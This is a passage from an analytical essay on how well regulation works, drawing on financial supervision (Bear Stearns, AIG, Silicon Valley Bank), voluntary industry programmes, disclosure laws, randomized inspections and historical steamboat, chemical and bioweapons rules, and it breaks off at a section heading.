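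Compulsory supervision did not prevent similar failures. Cox told the Senate that the SEC had borrowed its standards from commercial banking, where they also proved inadequate, and that 12 banks and savings institutions had failed so far that year. Two days after he testified, Washington Mutual, which had two federal regulators, became the largest bank failure in US history. Firms under compulsory supervision also had some choice of regulator. Agarwal and colleagues note that the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form in 2007, which moved it to the Office of Thrift Supervision and away from regulators that had been scrutinising its lending.

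### Leaving derivatives alone

The government had gone further with derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked whether privately traded derivatives needed more regulation. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the SEC opposed her. In December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which excluded most privately traded derivatives between large firms from federal regulation, apart from some rules against fraud.

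Supporters of the Act argued that banks and large companies could protect themselves without a regulator's help. They also worried that firms might refuse to honour these contracts if courts treated them as illegal futures, and that strict rules would drive the business to London. Legal certainty was a reasonable goal, but Congress could have provided it and still required firms to report their contracts.

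The fastest-growing contracts were credit default swaps, in which one firm pays another if a borrower defaults. By September 2008 they covered $58 trillion of debt, twice as much as in 2006. That total greatly overstates what firms could have lost, because many contracts cancelled each other out, but officials had no reliable way to work out who owed what to whom. Cox told the Senate that no regulator had authority to require even minimal disclosure.

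That month the insurer AIG ran short of cash, partly because it had sold swaps on mortgage investments and had to hand over more collateral as those investments lost value. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion to prevent its collapse. The 2000 Act seems only partly to blame, because AIG's parent company had a supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which could have asked about the swaps. But the Act had left other agencies unable to write rules for a growing market without new legislation from Congress. In 2010 Congress required firms to report their swaps and to settle many of them through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect collateral from both.

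### Silicon Valley Bank

Unlike the SEC in 2008, the Federal Reserve had legal authority over Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups. The bank's assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

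Some of the Federal Reserve's powers had been cut back. KQED reports that Congress loosened the rules for medium-sized banks in 2018, and that the Federal Reserve's changes the next year exempted all but the biggest banks from the strictest scrutiny. These changes allowed Silicon Valley Bank to hold less capital and cash than it otherwise would have. RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the Federal Reserve's own review, which concluded that stricter requirements might not have saved the bank but would probably have made it more resilient.

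Supervisors left other powers unused. When it announced the review, the Federal Reserve (2023) accepted that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not done enough about those they did find. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2022 supervisors began drafting an agreement that would have committed the bank to improvements, but they had not delivered it before the bank failed. They still had the power to order a bank to stop an unsafe practice after the 2018 law.

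Michael Barr, who led the review, also believed that "a shift in the stance of supervisory policy impeded effective supervision" (quoted in bankregblog, *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*). This would explain why examiners hesitated to use powers they still had. But the shift took place under his predecessor, Randal Quarles, so Barr was partly judging an approach to his job that competed with his own.

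American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* disputes the emphasis on deregulation and points instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate rises. Higher rates explain why Silicon Valley Bank's bonds lost value, but thousands of other banks faced the same rates and survived. This suggests that the bank's choices, and its supervisors' slowness to challenge them, mattered more.

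The evidence that supervisors failed to use the powers they had is somewhat stronger than the evidence that they lacked powers they needed. The review found specific warnings that supervisors did not follow up, but it could not establish that stricter requirements would have saved the bank.

### Do money, strictness and attention make a difference?

Bear Stearns and Silicon Valley Bank became famous because they failed, so their cases provide little evidence of how well supervision usually works. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing large numbers of countries or banks.

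CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (2024) traces a debate about public enforcement to a 2006 study by Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer. They concluded that investors' right to sue helped stock markets grow, while enforcement by public agencies had little effect. The World Bank gave governments similar advice. But the study measured public enforcement by the formal powers agencies had, such as the power to issue orders.

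Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and private enforcement of securities laws*, counted regulators' staff and budgets. Canada had nearly 39 securities regulatory staff per million people, while Spain had just over eight. France scored well above average on formal powers, but its regulator's budget, relative to the size of the economy, was only about a third of the average. They tested how well each measure predicted the size of a country's stock market, using staffing data for 38 countries and budget data for 34. When they included formal powers and resources in the same calculation, resources were statistically significant in seven of eight cases and formal powers in only one.

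Jackson and Roe's results are good evidence that a list of legal powers is a poor measure of an agency's strength, but weaker evidence that hiring more regulators makes markets grow. A country with many shareholders has more reason to pay for a large regulator, and Jackson and Roe think causation probably runs both ways. A large stock market is also not necessarily honest or stable. Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann (2014), in *Public enforcement of securities market rules*, avoided some of these problems by following a single agency, the SEC, from shortly after the Second World War to 2010. They found that firms complied better when the SEC's resources increased.

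Agarwal and colleagues compared how strictly state and federal regulators applied the same rules to the same US banks. Many state-chartered banks have both a state and a federal regulator, and since the mid-1990s the two have taken turns examining them, usually every 12 or 18 months. The schedule is fixed in advance, so the comparison is not distorted by federal examiners visiting mainly when a bank is in trouble.

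Federal examiners were much tougher than state examiners. They made 62% of the downgrades in banks' ratings between 1996 and 2010, and 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners were more likely to raise a rating. After federal examinations, banks held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits, but they did not lend noticeably less.

Tougher ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, but Agarwal and colleagues found that a bank was more likely to fail later if its state regulator had been especially lenient compared with its federal one. States with more lenient regulators also had more bank failures. State regulators disputed some of the data and objected that two of the four researchers worked for Federal Reserve banks. The difference between state and federal ratings is hard to explain away, because the regulators examined banks in a fixed rotation.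 The link to failures is less certain, since lenient states may have differed in other ways.

State regulators were more lenient when local unemployment was high, and when they had less money and fewer skilled staff. The researchers found no support for the idea that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. The likely reasons for the leniency are therefore concern about local jobs and a shortage of staff, either of which could make other agencies too lenient without any corruption.

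Hirtle and colleagues studied what happens when the same regulator pays more attention to a bank. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and supervisors spend extra time on the largest banks in each. A bank might be among the five largest in its district, while a bank of the same size elsewhere is the tenth largest. The researchers compared such banks to separate the effect of attention from the effect of size, according to the New York Federal Reserve's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2020).

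Banks that received more attention from supervisors had 15–25% fewer bad loans as a share of their lending. A 20% increase in supervisors' hours was associated with earnings that were 9–10% less volatile, which reduced the risk of failure about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. The benefits were greatest during downturns, and the banks that received more attention did not grow more slowly or earn less.

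The researchers could not measure failures directly because large banks rarely fail. They also could not see what supervisors did with the extra hours, and they acknowledge that the largest bank in a district may be safer for another reason, such as facing less competition. Still, supervisors may have made banks safer with little loss of lending or profits. The rotation study also found little loss of lending, but it found that profits fell under federal examiners.

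### Simple limits for a stretched regulator

Andrew Haldane, then a senior official at the Bank of England, and his colleague Vasileios Madouros proposed simpler rules as a different answer to the shortage of expertise. In a 2012 speech, *The Dog and the Frisbee*, they argued that a few simple measures may work better than elaborate models when the future is very uncertain. Their analogy was a dog that catches a frisbee by running so that the disc stays at a constant angle in its view, without calculating wind speed or gravity.

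International banking rules became longer and harder to check. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, was 30 pages long, and the third, in 2010, was 616. Regulators came to measure a bank's capital against its "risk-weighted" assets, which count a safe loan for less than a risky one. Because a large bank might make millions of calculations to find these weights, few officials could check the result.

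Suppose a bank has $330 billion of assets and $10 billion of capital. Its assets are 33 times its capital, so a loss of just over 3% would wipe it out. If its models say that the average asset should count for only 30% of its value, its risk-weighted assets are $99 billion and its capital ratio is just over 10%. The bank would have satisfied the SEC's voluntary programme, which required a ratio of 10% and set no limit on total borrowing. (An older SEC rule did limit the debts of brokerages to 15 times their capital, but it let them choose a different test instead and did not cover their parent companies.)

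Haldane and Madouros compared about 100 large banks using figures from the end of 2006. A simple leverage ratio, capital divided by total assets, distinguished the banks that later failed from those that survived better than the risk-weighted ratio did. The leverage ratio is also much easier to check, and a team of three at the SEC could have calculated it for Bear Stearns in minutes. This fits the theory that a weak agency should prefer limits whose violation is easy to see.

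The main reply is that a leverage ratio treats a government bond and a subprime mortgage alike. If it is the only limit, a bank can earn more by selling its bonds and buying risky mortgages without changing its ratio. Haldane's evidence cannot rule this out, because most of the world's banks did not face a binding leverage limit in 2006 and had little reason to get around one. A measure that was good at predicting failures might become less accurate once regulators rely on it.

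This is a good argument for using both kinds of limit, as the 2010 Basel agreement did. The simple limit protects against mistakes in the models, while the risk weights discourage banks from holding too many risky assets. One drawback is that the simple limit counts even very safe assets, such as government bonds, in full. In November 2025, US regulators loosened a leverage limit on the largest banks because they thought it discouraged those banks from trading government bonds.

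### The SEC and the Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

SEC chairman Paul Atkins told Congress in May 2025 that the agency had about 4,200 employees, down from about 5,000 a year earlier. In its *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025), the SEC said it would offer crypto companies "realistic paths to registration" and use its enforcement resources "judiciously". It had already dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase, a large crypto exchange. In March 2025 the commissioners took back the power to approve formal investigations, which the director of enforcement had held since 2009.

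Supporters of these changes say the SEC had been using lawsuits to make policy when it should have written clear rules. If so, bringing fewer cases could be an improvement. But the SEC has lost about a sixth of its staff while keeping nearly all its legal powers, so an index based on legal powers, the kind Jackson and Roe criticised, would hardly change.

Michelle Bowman became head of supervision at the Federal Reserve in June 2025. That autumn, its board planned to cut the staff of its supervision division by about 30%, to around 350 people, by the end of 2026. Bowman also told examiners to focus on serious financial risks and spend less time on banks' procedures and paperwork.

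The case of Silicon Valley Bank partly supports her approach, since a long list of findings did not lead the bank's managers or supervisors to deal with the most dangerous problem in time. Barr, who remained on the board, argued publicly for keeping supervision strong. The research on supervisors' hours suggests that less attention would make banks riskier. It can't be used to estimate how much riskier, because the planned cuts applied to the board's own division, while the 12 regional Federal Reserve banks employ most of the examiners. Any harm might take years to appear, because weakly supervised banks can look healthy, and even more profitable, until the next downturn.

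## Do voluntary programmes, disclosure and inspections change what firms do?

The best studies of bank supervision compared banks that received more attention from supervisors with similar banks that received less. Researchers have made similar comparisons for voluntary programmes, disclosure rules and inspections, mostly in pollution and workplace safety, where thousands of sites do measurable harm every year.

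Voluntary programmes are the hardest to judge because firms choose whether to join. A useless programme will look effective if the firms that join are already clean, and a useful one may look harmful if dirty firms join to improve their image. *Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Coglianese and Borck, 2009) reviews research on why firms join and what the programmes achieve. A good study has to account for why firms join before it can determine what a programme achieves.

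### Responsible Care

In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, and in 1989 the main US trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care. The association required its members to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

The codes listed actions to take but didn't specify results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies set their own targets, much as AI companies do in their voluntary commitments, and assessed their own progress. They also decided how fast to act, as with the informal agreement over the DC-10's cargo door. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".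 The association could expel a member but never had.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other US chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. Companies that joined were already dirtier than their competitors, and they then improved more slowly. A second test, which relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period, found no significant effect in either direction.

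The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Members kept improving at about their earlier pace, while other firms sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the firms outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members makes the programme look worse than it was.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem of who joins. A company joins as a whole, so whether a plant is a member depends partly on the company's other plants. An earlier version of the study gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the company, and its Louisiana plant becomes a member although nothing there has changed. Such differences let the researchers estimate the effect of membership itself,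 provided that the New Jersey clean-up does not affect the Louisiana plant in any other way.

A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership in a voluntary programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside it. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress. King and Lenox had already suggested a possible reason, which is that a company can point to its membership when activists or regulators complain, and then put less effort into reducing pollution.

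The programme may have done better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Membership appeared to prevent between 0.66 and 2.99 of these accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on the method. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most pollution harms outsiders. A firm that already wants to avoid accidents can benefit from good advice even if nobody enforces it.

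King later argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that successful programmes need outside pressure and impartial checks on compliance. From 2005, Responsible Care required members to hire independent auditors. Yet *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

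The auditors' task helps to explain these results. According to a draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not whether its emissions met any particular limit. A heavily polluting plant with well-kept procedures could therefore pass.

### The 33/50 programme

Government agencies also run voluntary programmes. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. Firms could refuse or drop out without penalty, and the EPA offered participants little except certificates, publicity and a chance to share technical advice.

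By the EPA's count, the country reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early. But the EPA measured cuts from a baseline three years before the programme began, so companies could take credit for cuts they had made before being invited to join.

*Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) examined 2,034 facilities belonging to 197 companies that had all joined the programme. Facilities that had made their own commitment to the EPA did not reduce their emissions any more than those that had not. This comparison could miss an effect that worked through company headquarters, since the facilities without a commitment also belonged to companies that had promised cuts. Bi and Khanna (2012) included facilities whose parent companies had not joined, and found that participants cut releases significantly faster than non-participants.

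The disagreement over 33/50 is typical. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) describes the evidence on national programmes as mixed. It also reports that companies the government had inspected before 33/50 were more likely both to join and to reduce their emissions. In another programme it reviewed, the threat of regulation helped explain reductions among both participants and non-participants.

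Even favourable estimates of the effect of voluntary programmes tend to be small. A 2007 article in *Resources* put the likely upper limit at a reduction of about 5% in energy use or carbon emissions. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, concluded that voluntary programmes are at best a modest supplement to regulation and depend on the threat of it.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

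The strongest counterexample comes from nuclear power. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, US operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within the year. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) lists its main activities as evaluating plants, training staff, analysing problems and helping operators to solve them. INPO keeps its evaluations confidential. However, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, chief executives see a ranking of plants from best to worst at a closed annual meeting.

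The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credited the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with a large part in transforming nuclear safety. His evidence is a detailed history. Nearly all the operators joined at once, so there were no similar plants outside INPO to compare them with. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and probably deserves some of the credit.

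INPO could draw on pressures that Responsible Care lacked. The NRC can shut down a plant, and Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. An executive who ignored INPO's private criticism therefore risked action by a regulator with much stronger powers.

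Operators also had reason to fear each other's mistakes, which is the point of Rees's title. Under US law, if a nuclear accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of other reactors must help pay. The damage to the industry's prospects can be much greater than these payments. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, while Wallace counts 100 cancelled plants and 32 years without a new licence. High interest rates and weak demand for electricity contributed to the cancellations, but executives could reasonably believe that another accident would destroy the industry.

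Insurance turned this shared interest into a practical requirement to join INPO, although membership is formally voluntary. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site, and only one company, a mutual insurer owned by the industry, currently provides it. Jack Devanney, a writer and strong critic of the NRC, says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

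Nuclear operators were also few and mostly sold electricity at government-regulated prices, so they had less reason than chemical companies to cut corners to beat a competitor. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). James Ellis, who had previously run INPO, discussed why other industries cannot replicate INPO in his talk *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015).

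### When publishing information works

Researchers could measure the effects of Responsible Care and 33/50 only because of a disclosure law. Since 1987 the Toxics Release Inventory has required manufacturing plants to report how much of each listed chemical they release, but it does not limit those releases. It covers plants with at least ten full-time employees that make or process 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or use more than 10,000 pounds. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. A disclosure rule can therefore be valuable even if it changes nobody's behaviour, because researchers can use the data to test whether other policies work.

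It is harder to say whether the inventory itself reduced pollution. Reported releases fell steeply, but no comparable records exist from before 1987, and plants across the country started reporting at the same time. Other laws also became stricter in those years. Companies estimate their own releases, so a change in their methods can look like a change in pollution.

The inventory regularly ranked Ohio among the most polluted states in the country, and the bad publicity led the state's environmental agency to start a voluntary programme in 2007. It invited 100 of the largest emitters, and 44 joined. Griffiths and colleagues compared the invited plants with other polluters in the state before and after the programme, and found that the invited plants significantly reduced their air emissions whether or not they joined. Being invited may have mattered more than joining, because managers learned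 from the invitation that officials had noticed them. Some of the fall may be chance, since a plant that makes a list of top emitters in one year is likely to emit less in a later one.

Drinking water provides a clearer test. In the late 1990s a federal law began to require US water suppliers to publish annual reports on contaminants and any violations of safety standards. Large suppliers had to mail the report to every customer, while small ones could publicise it in less direct ways. The economists Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the reports reduced total violations by 30–44% and the more serious health violations by 40–57% among suppliers that had to mail them.

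These customers could not switch suppliers, so they must have applied pressure in other ways, such as complaining to local politicians, or managers must have acted to avoid embarrassment. The reports made this easier because they came to customers' homes, contained information that only the regulator had known, and listed violations of legal limits, which are easier to understand than a figure in pounds of toluene. The result still depends on honest testing, since suppliers take many of their own samples and some may have reduced recorded violations by choosing when and where to test.

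Voluntary disclosure is much easier to manipulate. The US Department of Energy once ran a registry where companies could report cuts in greenhouse gas emissions from their successful projects and leave out the rest of their business. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study that found participants' emissions rose while those of non-participants fell.

### Surprise visits in California

Inspectors can find out what a firm has not reported. Agencies usually inspect the most dangerous workplaces, which would distort a comparison with uninspected ones, but California's safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in hazardous industries for inspection.

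*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs (Levine, 2012). The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or business survival, although a sample of this size could miss small effects.

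The study measured the added effect of a visit, and probably understates the agency's overall effect. Employers in the comparison group knew that an inspector could come and fine them, so some were presumably already taking more care than they would have without any inspections.

The same researchers later studied a much larger federal programme, which Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, describes as targeting workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Some inspections were again assigned at random among eligible workplaces. The researchers found that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over the next five years. They also estimated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing workplaces where they were likely to do the most good.

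### Two experiments in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when plants no longer choose and pay their own auditors. They worked with the state regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups.

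| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed price |
| Who checks the readings | Hardly anyone | Independent engineers, who repeat a random sample |
| What accuracy earns | Nothing, and perhaps the loss of a client | Higher pay, in the second year |

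Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied, and the plants then polluted less. The same firms did the auditing under both systems, so incentives, rather than a lack of skill, probably caused the false reports. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed.

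Accurate reports changed the plants' conduct because the regulator could act on them. It had the power to close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and tended to use such powers against the worst polluters. Without a dishonest auditor to conceal its pollution, a plant had to clean up or risk these penalties.

The other experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), concerned the government's own inspectors and covered 960 plants. The researchers helped the regulator double the rate of inspection at a random group of plants, and required it to assign the extra visits at random. Officials carried out the plan, and these plants were more than twice as likely to receive a visit and a citation for breaking the rules. But the plants only slightly increased their compliance, and the regulator was no more likely to impose costly penalties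 on them.

How the regulator usually chooses which plants to inspect explains much of this. When officials chose for themselves, they visited half of the plants less than once a year and those they expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. They reserved severe punishment for extreme polluters. Suppose that 5% of plants are bad enough for officials to punish. One hundred random visits will find about five of them. If officials use complaints and past records to visit these plants three times as often, the same number of visits will find about 15. A plant that is only moderately over the limit will escape punishment either way, so doubling its inspections adds almost nothing to its expected penalty.

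Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the visits officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. This is a good argument for letting inspectors use their judgement, although they could also use that freedom to avoid a friend's factory or demand bribes. The researchers also found that officials had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

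Random visits worked better in California than in Gujarat, but the two programmes differed. California drew its random sample from industries it already knew to be dangerous, and its inspectors could fine employers for ordinary violations and make them fix the hazards. In Gujarat, the extra visits mostly produced citations that carried no serious penalty.

### Checks, penalties and rare disasters

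The instruments with the clearest effects mostly combined a check that firms could not control with a penalty they had reason to fear.

| Instrument | Who checked the firms | What firms had to fear | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The firms themselves | Expulsion, which never happened | More pollution than at similar plants, but probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care after 2005 | Paid auditors, who examined management systems | The same | No discernible change |
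| 33/50 | The firms, in reports the law required | Little, apart from possible regulation | Disputed |
| INPO | Experienced inspectors from outside the plant | The NRC, loss of insurance and their peers' anger | Probably large, but without a comparison group |
| Water reports | Largely the suppliers, under government testing rules | Angry customers and officials | 30–44% fewer violations |
| California's inspections | State inspectors | Fines and orders to fix hazards | 9% fewer injuries |
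| Gujarat's reformed audits | Auditors whom the plant did not choose or pay | Closure, for the worst polluters | Less pollution |
| Gujarat's extra inspections | State inspectors | Citations, and rarely anything worse | Slight |

These cases differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. The main exception is Responsible Care's apparent effect on accidents, which suggests that advice alone can help when a firm would suffer much of the harm itself. The water reports are a partial exception, because public anger took the place of a fine.

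All of the measured effects concern harms that happen often. Researchers could detect a 9% fall in injuries among a few hundred workplaces because people get hurt at work every week. If an inspection halved a plant's 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a disastrous explosion, a trial would need about 470,000 plant-years in each group (for example, 470,000 plants observed for one year) to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had one of the largest datasets in this field, and it contained at most about 46,000 plant-years in total. For a disaster that could happen only once, researchers could not measure a change in frequency at all.

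A good record on common harms is not enough to show that a firm is preventing rare disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had treated its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so a manager can reduce one while neglecting the other. Inspectors can look for conditions that might lead to a disaster, such as a faulty alarm or an overdue repair, and researchers can measure whether firms correct them. But both have to assume that they have identified the conditions that could cause a disaster.

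## Do weak rules lead to stronger ones or block them?

A weak rule that does little to prevent a disaster may still affect which rules come next. Supporters of modest laws often call them a first step. A weak law can give a few officials the job of learning about an industry, and the records they collect may show that the law is inadequate. Firms that already comply may want their competitors held to a stricter standard. Legislators may find it easier to amend an existing law than to pass a new one.

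Critics fear that a weak law will prevent stronger ones. It can persuade voters that the government has dealt with a problem, so they stop asking for more. Firms plan their business around the law's terms and then fight to keep them. A weak law may also override stronger local laws.

### Steamboats

In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. Congress passed a safety act that July. Under the act, a steamboat owner asked a federal judge to appoint an inspector, then paid the inspector $5 to check the hull and $5 to check the boilers (Mashaw 2008). Like the factories in Gujarat, the owners paid the people who checked them. The act did not define a safe boiler, and no agency supervised the inspectors.

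The act also relied on liability by treating an explosion as evidence of negligence. But victims brought few lawsuits, partly because many owners could not be made to pay damages, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994).

Boilers kept exploding after the 1838 act. In 1848 the commissioner of patents told the Senate that no device could reliably prevent explosions, and passed on complaints about the act that he had gathered from customs officials and others. An encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, counts seven explosions that killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress acted again. The wreck of the *Henry Clay* near New York in July 1852, with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats aboard, may have been the final push. The new act passed 33 days later, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other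 Red Flags* (2026).

| | 1838 act | 1852 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the inspectors | Local federal judges | A federal inspection service with nine supervising inspectors |
| Who paid them | The boat's owner | The government |
| How they tested boilers | However they liked | With water at one and a half times the working pressure, every year |
| Who could run the engines | Anyone the owner thought competent | Engineers with a licence |

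The U.S. Congress also barred officials from issuing papers to a passenger steamboat that did not comply, which made the 1852 act a strong instrument.

Langlois and his co-authors estimated the rate of boiler explosions per million passenger-miles on the western rivers between 1825 and 1860. They found no effect of the 1838 act. Their main estimate implies about 65% fewer explosions after the 1852 act than they would otherwise have expected. Travel had been getting safer for decades, as boilermakers improved their methods and a new pump kept water flowing into the boilers while a boat was docked. The researchers allowed for this trend, but they also found a drop when they moved the starting date in their analysis to 1854 or 1856, so other changes in the 1850s may explain part of the drop.

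Even the 1852 act left enforcement largely to local officials. In 1865 the *Sultana*, an overloaded steamboat with a badly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress put the inspectors under a stronger central authority in 1871.

This is the sequence that supporters of weak laws hope for, but it is unclear how much the 1838 act contributed. Fourteen years of experience showed Congress what the act lacked. It also gave owners on the western rivers a reason to support reform, because they wanted the government to pay for inspections. But Congress already knew about pressure tests before the act. In 1832, a House committee had proposed testing boilers every three months, in a bill that did not pass. The 1838 act may have helped lead to real inspection, or it may have reduced the demand for it.

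### Toxic chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 lasted much longer without repair. It required companies to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without new tests. To make a company test one of them, the EPA usually had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it, and then write a formal rule, which could take years. The EPA therefore often needed evidence of danger before it could demand the tests that would provide such evidence. In its first three decades under the act, it required tests for only about 200 existing chemicals.

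The Toxic Substances Control Act looked strong because it let the EPA ban chemicals. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency used this power to ban most products containing asbestos, which was already well known to cause cancer. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991. The law required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" way of making a chemical safe enough, and the judges ruled that the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. After that, the EPA had little hope of banning chemicals with weaker evidence against them, and it largely stopped trying.

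Congress did not fix the act until 2016. The new law removed the "least burdensome" requirement, set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals and let the EPA order tests directly. In 2024 the agency banned the only form of asbestos that companies still imported.

Much of the pressure for reform came from states, which had begun to restrict chemicals themselves. Manufacturers wanted one national standard, and they accepted a stronger EPA partly in return for new limits on what states could do. The 1976 act had not stopped the states from creating this pressure, but it had given the chemical industry forty years of favourable rules to defend in court and in Congress.

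The choice in 1976 may still have been between a weak act and none. The act also gave the EPA a list of chemicals in use and a staff who reviewed new ones, and both were useful after 2016. The strongest criticism of the act is that it imposed a burden of proof that made its strongest power nearly unusable, and that only Congress could remove.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans an entire class of weapons but provides no inspectors to check that countries have given them up. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

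The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's role until 1992.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to strengthen it. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but many did not, and they faced no penalty. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain sites and accept visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would put military and commercial secrets at risk without catching cheats. The talks collapsed that year.

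In 1968 Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical weapons, because it expected agreement on biological weapons to be easier. Negotiations on chemical weapons continued for another two decades and produced a 1993 treaty with its own inspectors. This could mean that waiting for a strong treaty works better than accepting a weak one.

But a ban on chemical weapons is easier to verify than a ban on biological ones. A country needs large quantities of chemical weapons to fight a war, while a small laboratory can grow dangerous bacteria and may have a legitimate reason to do so. The end of the Cold War also helped the chemical negotiators. The weak biological treaty did not stop countries from negotiating over verification for six years, so the main obstacles to a stronger one may have been that verification was hard and powerful members did not want it.

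### Why these histories cannot settle the question

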